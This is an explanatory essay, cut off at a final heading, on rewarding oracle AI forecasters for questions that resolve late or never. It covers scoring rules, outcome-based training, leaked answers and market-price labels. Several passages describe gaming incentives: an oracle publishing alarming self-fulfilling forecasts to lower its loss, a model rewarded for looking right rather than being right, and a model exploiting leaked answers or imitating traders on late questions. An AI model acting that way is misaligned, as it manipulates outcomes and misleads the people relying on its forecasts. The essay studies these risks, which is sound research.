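# How to reward an oracle AI on questions that resolve late or never

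## What an oracle is rewarded for, and when the truth is missing

An oracle is an AI system whose only output is answers to questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) traces the idea to a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. The original attraction was safety. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) presents the oracle as a way to restrain a possibly dangerous AI by leaving it one channel to the outside world. An oracle still affects the world, because people act on its answers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a recent version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They want a predictor with no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about, and they expect it to be useful for forecasting and scientific work.

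Many of the questions people most want to ask an oracle are about the future, or what to do about it. These questions are hard to train on because scoring an answer requires a correct answer to compare it with, which may not be known.

### Training by reward

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used this procedure to train GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about events in the news. One question was whether the Trump administration would announce a suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on imports from India before March 1, 2026. The model received only articles published by January 15. It wrote out some reasoning, then gave a probability. A separate system, which did not see the forecast, used later news to establish what had happened. A question's resolution is the moment when its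 true answer is settled and a forecast can be scored.

The model answered each question eight times, with some randomness, so the eight probabilities differed. Training then made the better-than-average attempts likelier and the worse-than-average ones less likely. For example, if four attempts gave 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the event happened, and the penalty was the squared distance from the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No), the penalties would be 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, with an average of 0.30. The last two attempts have below-average penalties, so the update would favour the reasoning that led to 60% and, more strongly, the reasoning that led to 80%, even though only the probabilities are graded.

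A single outcome can move the model in the wrong direction. If the true chance of an event was 20%, it still happens one time in five, and when it does, the update moves the model towards 80%. The updates average out in the right direction only over many questions. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a forecast of 70% is calibrated only in aggregate, since about 30% of the events that get a perfectly calibrated 70% don't happen. An oracle therefore needs a great many scored answers, which are harder to get when the truth is missing.

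### Proper scoring rules

The choice of scoring formula also matters a lot. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a help page on a forecasting website, describes a formula that looks sensible but fails, in which a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to whatever happened. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, an honest forecaster reports one in six and can expect a score of about 0.72. Reporting 5% raises the expected score to 0.80, and reporting zero raises it to 0.83. A model trained on this formula would learn to push its forecasts to 0% or 100%.

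A proper scoring rule is a formula under which stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit Glenn Brier with first looking for a rule that forecasters couldn't exploit by reporting dishonestly, in 1950, and John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the property, in 1956. Let S(P, Q) be the penalty a forecaster expects from reporting P while believing Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q.

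Two such rules are common. The Brier score of a report r is (r − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened: ln r after a Yes and ln(1 − r) after a No. It is never above zero, and higher is better. The rules differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. The Brier score can't exceed 1, while the log score can fall without limit. Metaculus calculates that, under the log score, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 when right and loses a further 2.3 when wrong.

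If an event has true chance p and the oracle reports r, its Brier loss is (1 − r)² with probability p and r² otherwise. The expected loss is lowest when r = p, so the oracle does best by reporting honestly.

Expected loss = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

= r² − 2pr + p

= (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the penalty for reporting anything other than the true chance, and it is zero only when r = p. The second term comes from the uncertainty of the event and doesn't depend on r.

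That second term is often the larger one. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, points out that a forecaster who gives the true probability still expects a score of 0.25 on an even-odds event and 0.09 on an event with a 10% chance. Missing the true probability by ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the expected score. A raw Brier score therefore depends on the difficulty of the questions as much as on the skill of the forecaster.

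Turtel and colleagues trained a model with the Brier score as its reward, which lowered its average Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165 on 965 questions kept out of training. The events happened 28.5% of the time, so a forecaster who answered 28.5% to every question would have scored about 0.204. The trained model clearly beat that, but nobody can tell how much of its 0.165 is error and how much is p(1 − p), because nobody knows p, the true chance of each event.

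They also trained copies of the model on other proper rules. Of the five, the Brier-trained copy had the best Brier score, while the log-trained copy's probabilities matched observed frequencies most closely. Every strictly proper rule has the same best answer, but a finite amount of training doesn't fully reach it, and the choice of rule affects where the model ends up.

### Three ways for the truth to go missing

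The algebra implicitly assumed that somebody eventually observes the outcome and that p stays the same whatever the oracle reports. Many important questions violate at least one of these assumptions.

Sometimes the truth merely comes late. Suppose someone asks an oracle in 2026 whether any fusion power station will be selling electricity by the end of 2036. The question is clear and the outcome will be public, so the Brier score can be used to grade the answer, but the grade may take ten years to arrive.

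In other cases the truth depends on the oracle's answer. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, describes an invented bank, flourishing in 1932, that collapses because depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent. He contrasts this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit. A trusted oracle could cause a similar collapse by publishing a forecast that a bank will fail. A forecast is self-fulfilling if it comes true partly because somebody made it. A forecast can also make itself false. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a traffic service that predicts an empty road and so fills it with drivers.

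When a forecast can affect the outcome, the oracle can lower its expected loss by changing what happens. Suppose a run on a sound bank has a 5% chance if the oracle publishes 5%. The expected Brier loss is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. If publishing 99% would scare enough depositors to make a run 99% likely, the expected loss of that forecast is 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099. Both forecasts are accurate once published, but the alarming one scores better. The report can now reduce the term p(1 − p), which it couldn't change while p was fixed. This doesn't show that a trained oracle would seek out such forecasts, but it does show that a good score no longer guarantees what it did for the comet.

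Some questions never resolve. Suppose a government asks an oracle what unemployment will be in two years if it raises the minimum wage, and what it will be if it doesn't. If the government raises the wage, it can check the first prediction two years later, but it can never check the second. It therefore can't tell whether the advice was good, because the advice is a claim about the difference between the two outcomes. The oracle's answers also affect which prediction gets checked. If it predicts high enough unemployment under one option, the government will avoid that option and the prediction will go untested.

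Armstrong and O'Rourke face the same difficulty with an oracle that picks research projects to fund, and suggest a partial solution. The funder backs the oracle's choice and a second project drawn at random, then rewards the oracle by how much better its choice turned out. That seems workable for grants, where a funder can afford two projects, but a country can't have two national minimum wages at once to compare.

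Real questions often combine these problems. A pessimistic forecast about fusion in 2036 might drive away the investors who would have made it happen. The truth would then be known only years later, and it would depend on the oracle's answer.

### Why not simply wait?

Saving an oracle's forecasts and scoring them once the answers are known is a bad way to train it, though it is the obvious plan for questions that resolve late.

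The first problem with waiting for the outcome is that the model will be obsolete by then. A forecast made in 2026 about 2036 can't be scored until 2036, long after the developer has replaced the model that made it. The developer could still use such outcomes to train a newer model, by asking it the old questions with the intervening news hidden, but the person who asked in 2026 will have had to act on an answer from a model trained without them. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call waiting for resolution impractical even for testing, because it can take months or years. Turtel and colleagues trained on questions that looked only 7 to 90 days ahead.

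The second problem is that few long-range questions ever get a score. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* examined past forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead and found them hard to learn from, partly because they were often too vague to judge. The questions that do get a score early are also a biased sample. The fusion question can resolve Yes in any year, but it can resolve No only at the end of 2036. If a developer trained the oracle in 2031 on the questions like this that had already resolved, every answer would be Yes, and the oracle would learn to expect Yes.

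Because of the p(1 − p) term, scores from small samples can mislead. Hoessly simulated one forecaster who knew every true chance and another whose reports were off by up to 20 percentage points. Over sets of 300 cases, their median Brier scores were 0.167 and 0.179. But 95% of the first forecaster's scores fell between 0.144 and 0.190, and 95% of the second's between 0.156 and 0.203, so one set of 300 could easily rank them in the wrong order. Giving both the same questions would reduce the noise. Still, an archive with a few dozen resolved forecasts provides little basis for judging an oracle, and even less for training one.

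Doing nothing about the gap is worse, because training will then reward something else in place of the truth. In *Recursive forecasting*, Arun imagines a model in 2032 whose developers could reward it with the truth only on forecasts that resolved within about a month. For longer forecasts, they had another model judge the answer immediately. The model's one-week forecasts are superb. Its three-month forecast of an election reads even better but is wrong, because training had rewarded it for looking right on questions that far ahead. The story is fiction, but the incentive is real enough, because training will reward whatever a developer can measure in time.

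So the developer has to choose deliberately what to reward. There are seven main proposals:

1. Train only on questions that have already resolved, with all later information hidden from the model (pastcasting), as Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, did with questions that looked days to several weeks ahead.
2. Put a proxy label, such as a market price or an expert estimate, in place of the missing outcome and reward the oracle for coming close to it.
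3. Put the same question to several forecasters and reward each one according to how its answer agrees with the others'.
4. Reward coherence, meaning probabilities that fit together under the laws of probability, so that no set of bets against them wins for certain.
5. Score each forecast against a later forecast of the same event, and only the last one against the truth, as Arun suggests.
6. Grade the steps of the reasoning instead of the result, which is the course that Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* recommends for tasks where outcome data is "somewhere between expensive and impossible" to gather.
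7. Keep the effects of the oracle's answers out of its training altogether, whether by the method of Bengio and colleagues or with a counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only on occasions when nobody reads its answer.

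## The case for training only on resolved outcomes

The first proposal is to train the oracle only on questions that have already resolved, scoring its answers against what happened, and to trust that the skill will carry over to questions that haven't resolved. *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), an essay by FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, describes this kind of scoring: "The grader is the world itself." A human judge may reward a forecast for sounding confident, and an AI judge may share the forecaster's blind spots, but scoring against a known outcome, such as an election result, avoids both problems.

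Turtel and colleagues make the argument more precisely in *Future-as-Label*. An AI judge that grades a forecast before the event has the same information as the forecaster, so its grade is only a second opinion. An outcome adds information that nobody had when the model answered. Outcomes are also cheap, because more arrive every day and nobody has to pay experts to label them.

### How the training works

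Researchers call the method outcome-based reinforcement learning. The developer collects questions about events that took place after the model's training data ends, so that the model can't remember the answers. For each question, the developer picks a date before the resolution and hides everything published after that date from the model. As described earlier, the model then makes several attempts at each question, typically four or eight, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely.

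The updates usually rely on an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). If the attempts earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the algorithm gives attempt i an "advantage" of

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

and adjusts the model in proportion to it. Comparing attempts at the same question helps because luck affects all of them. If an event with a 10% chance happens, every sensible attempt scores badly, and subtracting the average removes the part of the penalty that they share.

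The main attraction of pastcasting is speed. FutureSearch's benchmark, Bench to the Future 3, has 1,907 resolved questions, each with tens of thousands of web pages that the company saved before the question resolved. An agent researches a question using only these saved pages and gets its score at once. A full pass takes hours and costs about $2,000, whereas a live tournament yields a few hundred scores after months. According to FutureSearch, pastcasting also ranks systems in much the same order as live questions do.

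Developers can train the model on live questions instead. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that generates about 2,000 questions a day, stores the model's forecasts and updates the model as the events resolve. Nobody has to hide the answers, because they don't exist yet, but the model can't learn from a forecast until the event resolves.

### What the training has achieved

Four projects from the past year have used this method. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel and colleagues) used yes-or-no questions that a language model had generated from the news. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used open-ended questions, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine, to train a model called OpenForecaster. Both projects gave the model news articles. In *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026), the model searched the web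 itself during training, so the reward shaped its research as well as its forecasts. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this too, and asked each question on several dates before it resolved.

| Project | Model trained | Training questions | Before and after | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | Brier score 0.247 → 0.179 | Qwen3-235B: 0.211 |
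| Chandak and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | about 54,000 | 20,000-question trial: −0.009 → 0.086 (higher is better) | Final model beat GPT-OSS-120B |
| Afifi and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2,113 | Calibration error 0.185 → 0.128; final Brier score 0.254 | Claude Opus 4.5: Brier score 0.256 |
| Ye and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air (106B) | 1,028, most on several dates | Brier score on a 0–2 scale 0.731 → 0.626 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.624 |

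The number before each B is the model's size in billions of parameters. The test questions and scales differ between rows, so only numbers in the same row are comparable. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's predicted probabilities and how often the events happen.

Small models gain enough from training on resolved outcomes to match much larger ones. Sampling alone doesn't explain the gain. When Turtel and colleagues took the median of seven forecasts from the untrained Qwen3-32B, the Brier score improved only to 0.239.

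It is less clear how much of the gain is foresight. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. The untrained Qwen3-32B barely beat that, and both Claude Opus 4.5 and the trained model of Afifi and colleagues did slightly worse. Afifi and colleagues deliberately made their test hard by keeping only questions priced between 10% and 90% on the betting market Polymarket, but the market itself scored 0.189. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) also reports that agents built on eight frontier models did worse on average than a constant 50% on about a quarter of its 287 questions.

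Ye and colleagues tried to separate the sources of their model's improvement. They saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had found, then had several models forecast from each set. The trained model's articles improved every model's score, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. The trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one when both read the same articles, and 0.035 better when neither had any. So most of the improvement came from turning evidence into sensible probabilities, and a good part of that came from better default guesses. That skill is still useful in an oracle, though more modest than better foresight.

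The choice of reward caused a problem of its own for Chandak and colleagues. Their model gives one answer and a probability q that it is right. It scores 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the answer has chance p of being right, the expected score is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q²

The expected score is highest, at p², when the stated confidence q equals p, the chance that the answer is right. The score therefore rewards honest confidence, but a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores only 0.01 on average, hardly more than the zero for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. A model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues then added a full point for a correct answer. This raised the guess's average score to 0.11 without changing the best q, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers.

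### Leaked answers

The method fails if the answer reaches the model before it forecasts, because training then rewards the model for spotting the leak. The leak can be in the question itself. Chandak and colleagues had a language model write questions from news articles and told it not to give the answers away, yet over 40% of the questions they selected contained the answer word for word. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made their model worse at forecasting, but the same amount of training improved it once they had removed the leaks.

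Searches also leak information about later events, even with a date limit. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got results about American politics, although January 6 meant little in American politics until the Capitol riot of 2021. One page had the wrong date, and another leaked information without being misdated, because a search engine that has learned from later events ranks old pages by what turned out to matter.

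It is harder to check what the model already knows. Developers publish a cutoff date for a model's knowledge, but Paleka and colleagues found signs that these dates are unreliable. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 gave the date of a November 2023 meeting between Biden and Xi after they told it that its cutoff was later. The model may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed the meeting in advance.

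Finally, the choice of questions can reveal the answer, as with the fusion questions that could only have resolved Yes. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model can deduce that the answer is No from the fact that it is being graded in 2025, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

All of these leaks can be at least partly fixed. Chandak and colleagues replaced web search with a fixed news archive and excluded articles from the month before a question resolved. Afifi and colleagues kept live search but blocked betting sites, dropped pages dated after the cutoff, and had another model check the rest. To limit leaks from memory, Paleka and colleagues suggest using a model's release date instead of its stated cutoff. To limit leaks from the choice of questions, they suggest keeping only questions on which every possible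 answer could have been confirmed by now.

### Drift towards 0% and 100%

A second fault came from the training algorithm. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on Polymarket questions with standard GRPO. The model put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0% or 100%.

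The problem comes from a step that the formula above leaves out, in which standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This keeps updates at a similar size from one question to the next. That is reasonable in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, but in forecasting it reduces how much the model learns from surprising outcomes.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 80%, and the model answers 70%, 80% and 90% equally often. If the event happens, the Brier penalties are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, with a standard deviation of about 0.033. If it doesn't, they are 0.49, 0.64 and 0.81, with a standard deviation of about 0.131. Dividing by these numbers shrinks the lesson from a No four times as much as the lesson from a Yes. Ye and colleagues show that, with large groups, the model then learns to report

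(p/σ₁) / [p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀]

instead of p, where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations after a Yes and a No. In the example this comes to about 94%. As the forecasts rise towards 94%, the gap between σ₁ and σ₀ widens and the target rises again.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, worked out the yes-or-no case and tested it on synthetic data with known probabilities. Under standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, the model gave the highest available probability to every outcome with a better than even chance and the lowest to all others. They then trained a language model to predict the results of gene-editing experiments. Its calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Its accuracy was almost the same either way (67% against 68%), so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

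The fix is to drop the division. When Turtel and colleagues did so in their 2025 project, the share of extreme forecasts fell from 39.3% to 7.9%. The model then began mixing Chinese into its English and breaking off sentences, so they added penalties for gibberish and for missing explanations. Chandak and colleagues, Ye and colleagues, and *Future-as-Label* also leave out the division. The problem it caused seems to be solved, at least for developers who know about it.

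### How AI forecasters compare with people

An unnoticed leak of the answers would inflate any pastcasting score. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's tournaments, casts doubt on claims, based on old questions, that AI matches the best human forecasters. Live contests are a better test because their questions are about events that haven't happened yet.

Metaculus runs a tournament between AI systems and its own professional forecasters. It scores a team of the ten best bots against a team of ten professionals, with zero meaning a draw. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, reports −0.26 for the summer, which is far too small a gap to distinguish from luck. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot that summer, down from nine in the spring.

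The other main comparison is with superforecasters, people with a record of out-predicting others. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses them as its human standard. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a worse Brier score for GPT-4.5 (0.101) than for superforecasters (0.081), and projected parity for late 2026. By July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems that were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters.

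That comparison is weaker than the one on Metaculus. The superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate how they would do now, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to relying on a 2024 baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the answer, but the institute concedes that the extrapolation gets less reliable with time. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* raises an objection that matters more for long-range questions, which is that the questions resolved so far are skewed towards the shortest horizons.

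On short questions, then, the best AI systems are now about as good as the best people. Outcome-based training doesn't fully explain this. Cassi AI's system, which led ForecastBench in July, searches for evidence and combines forecasts from several models. But developers can also use outcomes to improve a system in ways other than training. FutureSearch's bot was leading Metaculus's summer tournament when the company described it, and most of the work behind it consisted of testing changes on resolved questions and keeping those that scored better.

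### A fixed outcome and a short horizon

Pastcasting also removes the incentive to change what happens. If a bank failed in March, the model's answer in June can't affect that, so the model can't improve its score by making an alarming forecast that starts a run. Apart from exploiting leaks, it can only increase its reward by predicting better.

Live training gives up this protection. A system like *FutureWorld* makes each forecast before the outcome is settled, so a forecast that people read could affect its own score. The risk is small while the forecasts are only stored, but it would be real for a public oracle that kept learning from its own predictions. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained only on past events, but they mention that work on feedback from deployed models is under way.

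The drawback of this protection is that the model never learns how its own forecasts would affect outcomes. The archive records whether a bank survived without the oracle's warning, which may be a poor guide to whether it would survive with one. Pastcasting also doesn't help with questions that never resolve. For each minimum wage decision, the archive shows what happened but not what would have happened under the alternative.

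The model's memory limits which late-resolving questions can be used for training. A usable question has to start after the model's knowledge ends and resolve before training begins. If the knowledge ends in January 2026 and training begins in December, no question can span more than eleven months. In practice the spans are shorter. Afifi and colleagues, for example, used questions that spanned 7 to 90 days.

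A question asked in 2016 about 2026 has resolved by now, but a current model has read about most of the decade in between. The model keeps that knowledge even if documents are hidden from it, a problem that *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* calls parametric leakage. A developer could train a new model only on text from before 2016, but that model would lack everything written since, including most of what makes current models good. Older models allow questions with somewhat longer horizons than the newest ones do, and Paleka and colleagues note that the gap between a model's cutoff and its release has been shrinking.

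Training on questions in date order can shorten the horizon further. The result of an election reveals something about who won the primaries, so in 2025 Turtel and colleagues showed their model each question once, in order of date. They warned that repeating questions led to severe overfitting. Paleka and colleagues object that a model trained in this order has learned November's outcomes by the time it reaches December's questions, so it only practises forecasting a short way ahead. It is uncertain how much the order matters. Chandak and colleagues trained on their questions five times and saw no notable difference between sorting them by date and shuffling them.

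For a ten-year question, the proposal therefore depends on skill carrying over from questions that resolve within weeks to ones that take years. Chandak and colleagues found that training on forecasting also made their model better calibrated on tests of general knowledge and science. But training on yes-or-no questions alone barely improved its open-ended forecasts, and training on open-ended questions alone didn't improve its yes-or-no forecasts. If a change in the form of the question can block the transfer, a change from weeks to years might block it too.

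## The case for using crowd and expert forecasts as labels

The second proposal is to use forecasters' current probability for an event as the label. This provides a label today even for a question about 2036, which pastcasting can't do. The probability can come from a prediction market, a website that pools its users' estimates, or a panel of experts. On a market such as Polymarket, a Yes share pays a dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so people read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher can expect to profit by buying shares, and their buying pushes the price up. In training, the price m replaces the outcome y in the Brier score, so the penalty for a report r is (r − m)².

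These labels are available immediately, however late the question resolves. Experts can even supply them for questions that never resolve, such as what unemployment would have been if a government had adopted a minimum wage it rejected. The labels also vary less than outcomes. Of the four earlier attempts, at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, an outcome label gives the highest reward to the 80% attempt after a Yes and the 20% attempt after a No. The 60% attempt never gets the highest reward, even if 60% is exactly right. With a market price of 60% as the label, it gets the highest reward whichever way the question resolves.

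### Noise against bias

Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.7 and the market price is 0.6. An outcome label is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, so its variance (its average squared distance from 0.7) is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Over N similar questions, the average outcome has an expected squared error of 0.21/N. The average price label is 0.6 for any N, so its squared error stays at 0.01. The two errors are equal when N is 21, so outcomes are the better labels when there are more than about 21 similar questions.

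In general, the break-even number of similar questions is p(1 − p)/b², where p is the true chance and b is the error in the price. If the price were off by five points instead of ten, it would take 84 questions for outcomes to match the price's accuracy. If the price were off by two points, it would take 525.

This assumes that the prices are wrong in the same direction on every question. If they were ten points too low on half the questions and ten too high on the other half, their errors would average out too, and prices would be better labels than outcomes at any N. Outcomes catch up as N grows only because traders repeat the same errors across similar questions.

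In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a simulation. Market prices were a better guide to the true probability than outcomes when there were few similar events, but outcomes were better when there were many. The more biased the market was, the fewer similar events it took for outcomes to become the better guide.

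It is hard to say how many questions count as similar. Lee and colleagues give the example of American presidential elections, which come once every four years and only partly resemble elections elsewhere. When questions resolve soon, developers can compensate by training on many of them. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes training on about 10,000 resolved questions. Nobody has that many questions that were asked ten years before they resolved and whose answers aren't in a current model's training data, so the argument for using prices as labels is strongest for long-range questions.

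Lee and colleagues also suggest using a market price recorded partway through a question as its label. Suppose a new rocket has an even chance of passing its first test, then a 0.9 chance of reaching orbit if it passes and 0.5 if it fails. The overall chance is 0.7. If traders put the chance of passing at only 0.25, they will set the price at 0.6. After the test the price moves to 0.9 or 0.5, and over many such rockets these later prices average 0.7. Their variance is 0.04, so their average becomes a more accurate estimate than the early price after about four similar questions, compared with 21 if final outcomes are used.

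For a ten-year question, a developer might wait two years for a better market price instead of ten for the outcome. But traders may read the oracle's forecast before they set that later price, which can't happen with a price that is already fixed when the oracle answers.

### Levy's experiments

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of label is an Oxford thesis, Levy (2025), *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*. Levy first compared them on arithmetic, where the right answers are known. The test used school word problems with answers between 25 and 75, and Levy trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, on them in three ways. The first rewarded the model for getting close to the answer. The second treated the answer as a probability and drew a label from it at random, so an answer of 60 became a label of 100 with a 60% chance and 0 otherwise. The third rewarded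 the model only for using the right format.

After 512 problems, the model trained on exact answers got about 75% of problems right, and the one rewarded only for format got about 67.5%. The coin-flip models averaged about 65%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs. Levy concluded that the noise was usually "actively harmful", since these models did slightly worse than the format-only model, which had learned nothing about the answers. The test is strong evidence about the effect of noise, but it didn't measure the effect of bias, because the labels in the first version were exactly right, unlike market prices.

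Levy then trained on real questions, using the 512 yes-or-no markets on Polymarket with the most trading. The model saw each question, its rules and a short news summary written by another AI system. Its reward was

m ln r + (1 − m) ln(1 − r)

where m is the market price and r is the model's report. This is the log score the model would expect if the price were the true chance. Scores closer to zero are better, though even a perfect copy of a 60% price gets only −0.67.

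| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | −1.661 | −0.415 ± 0.120 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −0.975 | −0.305 ± 0.007 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.995 | −0.406 ± 0.275 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.62 ± 0.10 | not trained |

All three small models ended with better average scores than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, although the 7B result varied a lot between runs. Size made little difference after training, and Levy suspects the short summaries limited every model. With longer summaries, Claude improved considerably more than the small models.

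But Levy measured success against the same market prices that served as labels, so a model that copied a mistake in the price would score better than one that corrected it. Claude wasn't trained to match Polymarket prices, so the table mostly shows that small models can learn to imitate a market. It doesn't show that they predict events better than Claude.

The models Levy trained on outcomes consistently ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy used resolved questions from Metaculus and Manifold, another forecasting site, and let the models look up old versions of Wikipedia pages. Levy attributed the result to outcomes being too noisy to train on efficiently at this scale. But these runs also used different questions and a different source of information from the price runs, so the labels may not be the cause.

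In a note added in October 2026, Levy also points out that the experiments used standard GRPO, which includes the division that distorts training on outcomes. Levy now believes that this weakens the outcome results. The comparison is unfair to outcomes because the division doesn't distort training on prices. A price label is the same number whatever happens, so the division only changes the size of the update, and the best report is still m. The division also distorted the coin-flip arithmetic runs.

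The flaw probably doesn't explain the 50% answers, though, because it pushes forecasts towards 0% and 100%. Bereket and Leskovec's synthetic test also shows that a model can learn despite noise. The test had 20 categories of roughly 500 similar questions each, and without the division the model's calibration error was only 0.002. In 2025, Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the outcomes of real questions, and it matched OpenAI's much stronger o1. Levy's runs are therefore decent evidence that models learn faster from exact probabilities than from coin flips, but weak evidence that they learn better from market prices than from outcomes.

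### The ceiling

The main objection to using market prices as labels is that a model that copies the crowd can't forecast better than the crowd. The penalty (r − m)² is lowest when the model's forecast r equals the market price m, so a perfectly trained model will reproduce the market's prices, including its mistakes.

If market prices on similar questions scatter randomly around the true chance, a model trained on them that learns the general pattern will be closer to the truth than a typical price. But it can't remove errors that traders share, because the labels contain no evidence of them.

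Market prices can be very accurate when trading is busy and the question resolves soon. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines Polymarket prices for 1,136 basketball games in the 2026 season. The average gap between the prices and how often teams won was under three percentage points, and a model trained on price moves, trading volume and similar data couldn't improve on the prices. In a second test, on only 18 markets of mixed types, none of nine models beat the latest price on the Brier score. An oracle that only matched such a crowd would still be useful, because it could answer questions for which no market exists.

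An oracle meant to do better than the crowd needs some information from outcomes. The simplest way to provide it is a mixed label,

wm + (1 − w)y

where w is the weight on the price. In the example with a true chance of 0.7 and a price of 0.6, a weight of 0.3 gives labels that average 0.67 instead of 0.6, with a variance of about 0.10 instead of 0.21. The best weight for N similar questions is 21/(21 + N). With 21 questions, that means half price and half outcome, and the expected squared error is 0.005, half of what either label gives alone. With 189 questions the best weight on the price falls to a tenth. So the price matters most when data are scarce, and the ceiling rises as outcomes accumulate.

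Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026), in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, tested mixed labels on company takeovers. They trained GPT-4o to predict whether an announced deal would fail. For a forecast made just after the announcement, the label was a weighted average of the chance of failure implied by the target company's share price a week later (weight 0.3) and the eventual outcome (weight 0.7). If the share price implied a 20% chance of failure, the label was 6% for a deal that closed and 76% for one that collapsed. The weight on the price fell to zero as the deal neared its end.

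On 404 later deals, the model had a Brier score of 0.151, weighting successes and failures equally. Probabilities taken from share prices scored 0.199, even after a statistical correction. When Jajal and colleagues removed the price from the labels, the model's score worsened to 0.181 and its calibration error rose from 0.039 to 0.081. The system had other advantages, including training on explanations written with hindsight, which helped about as much as including the price. Still, this is good evidence that a model can learn from market prices and then beat them, at least on questions that typically resolve within months.

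In an earlier project, *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) generated 73,632 forecasts on resolved questions and kept those that were more accurate than the crowd's. Selecting forecasts by outcome favours overconfidence, so they also dropped any forecast more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's and averaged each remaining forecast with the crowd's. For example, if the crowd gave 60% and the event happened, forecasts of 70% and 90% were both more accurate, but the 90% was dropped and the 70% became a training target of 65%.

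Lee and colleagues suggest a variant for reinforcement learning that rewards the model based on outcomes but penalizes it for deviating from the market price. The penalty would be smaller for markets with few participants.

None of these mixtures helps directly with a question about 2036, which has no outcome yet to mix in. The remaining option is to use outcomes as labels where they exist and prices for the rest. The oracle would learn to beat the crowd on short questions, and prices would keep its long-range answers sensible. Lee and colleagues discuss using market prices for unresolved questions but don't test it.

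The plan has an obvious weakness, because the model can infer from a question's resolution date which kind of label to expect. It could learn to forecast events well on questions that resolve soon but merely predict the traders' forecasts on questions that resolve late, much like the model in Arun's story.

### What bends a long-dated price

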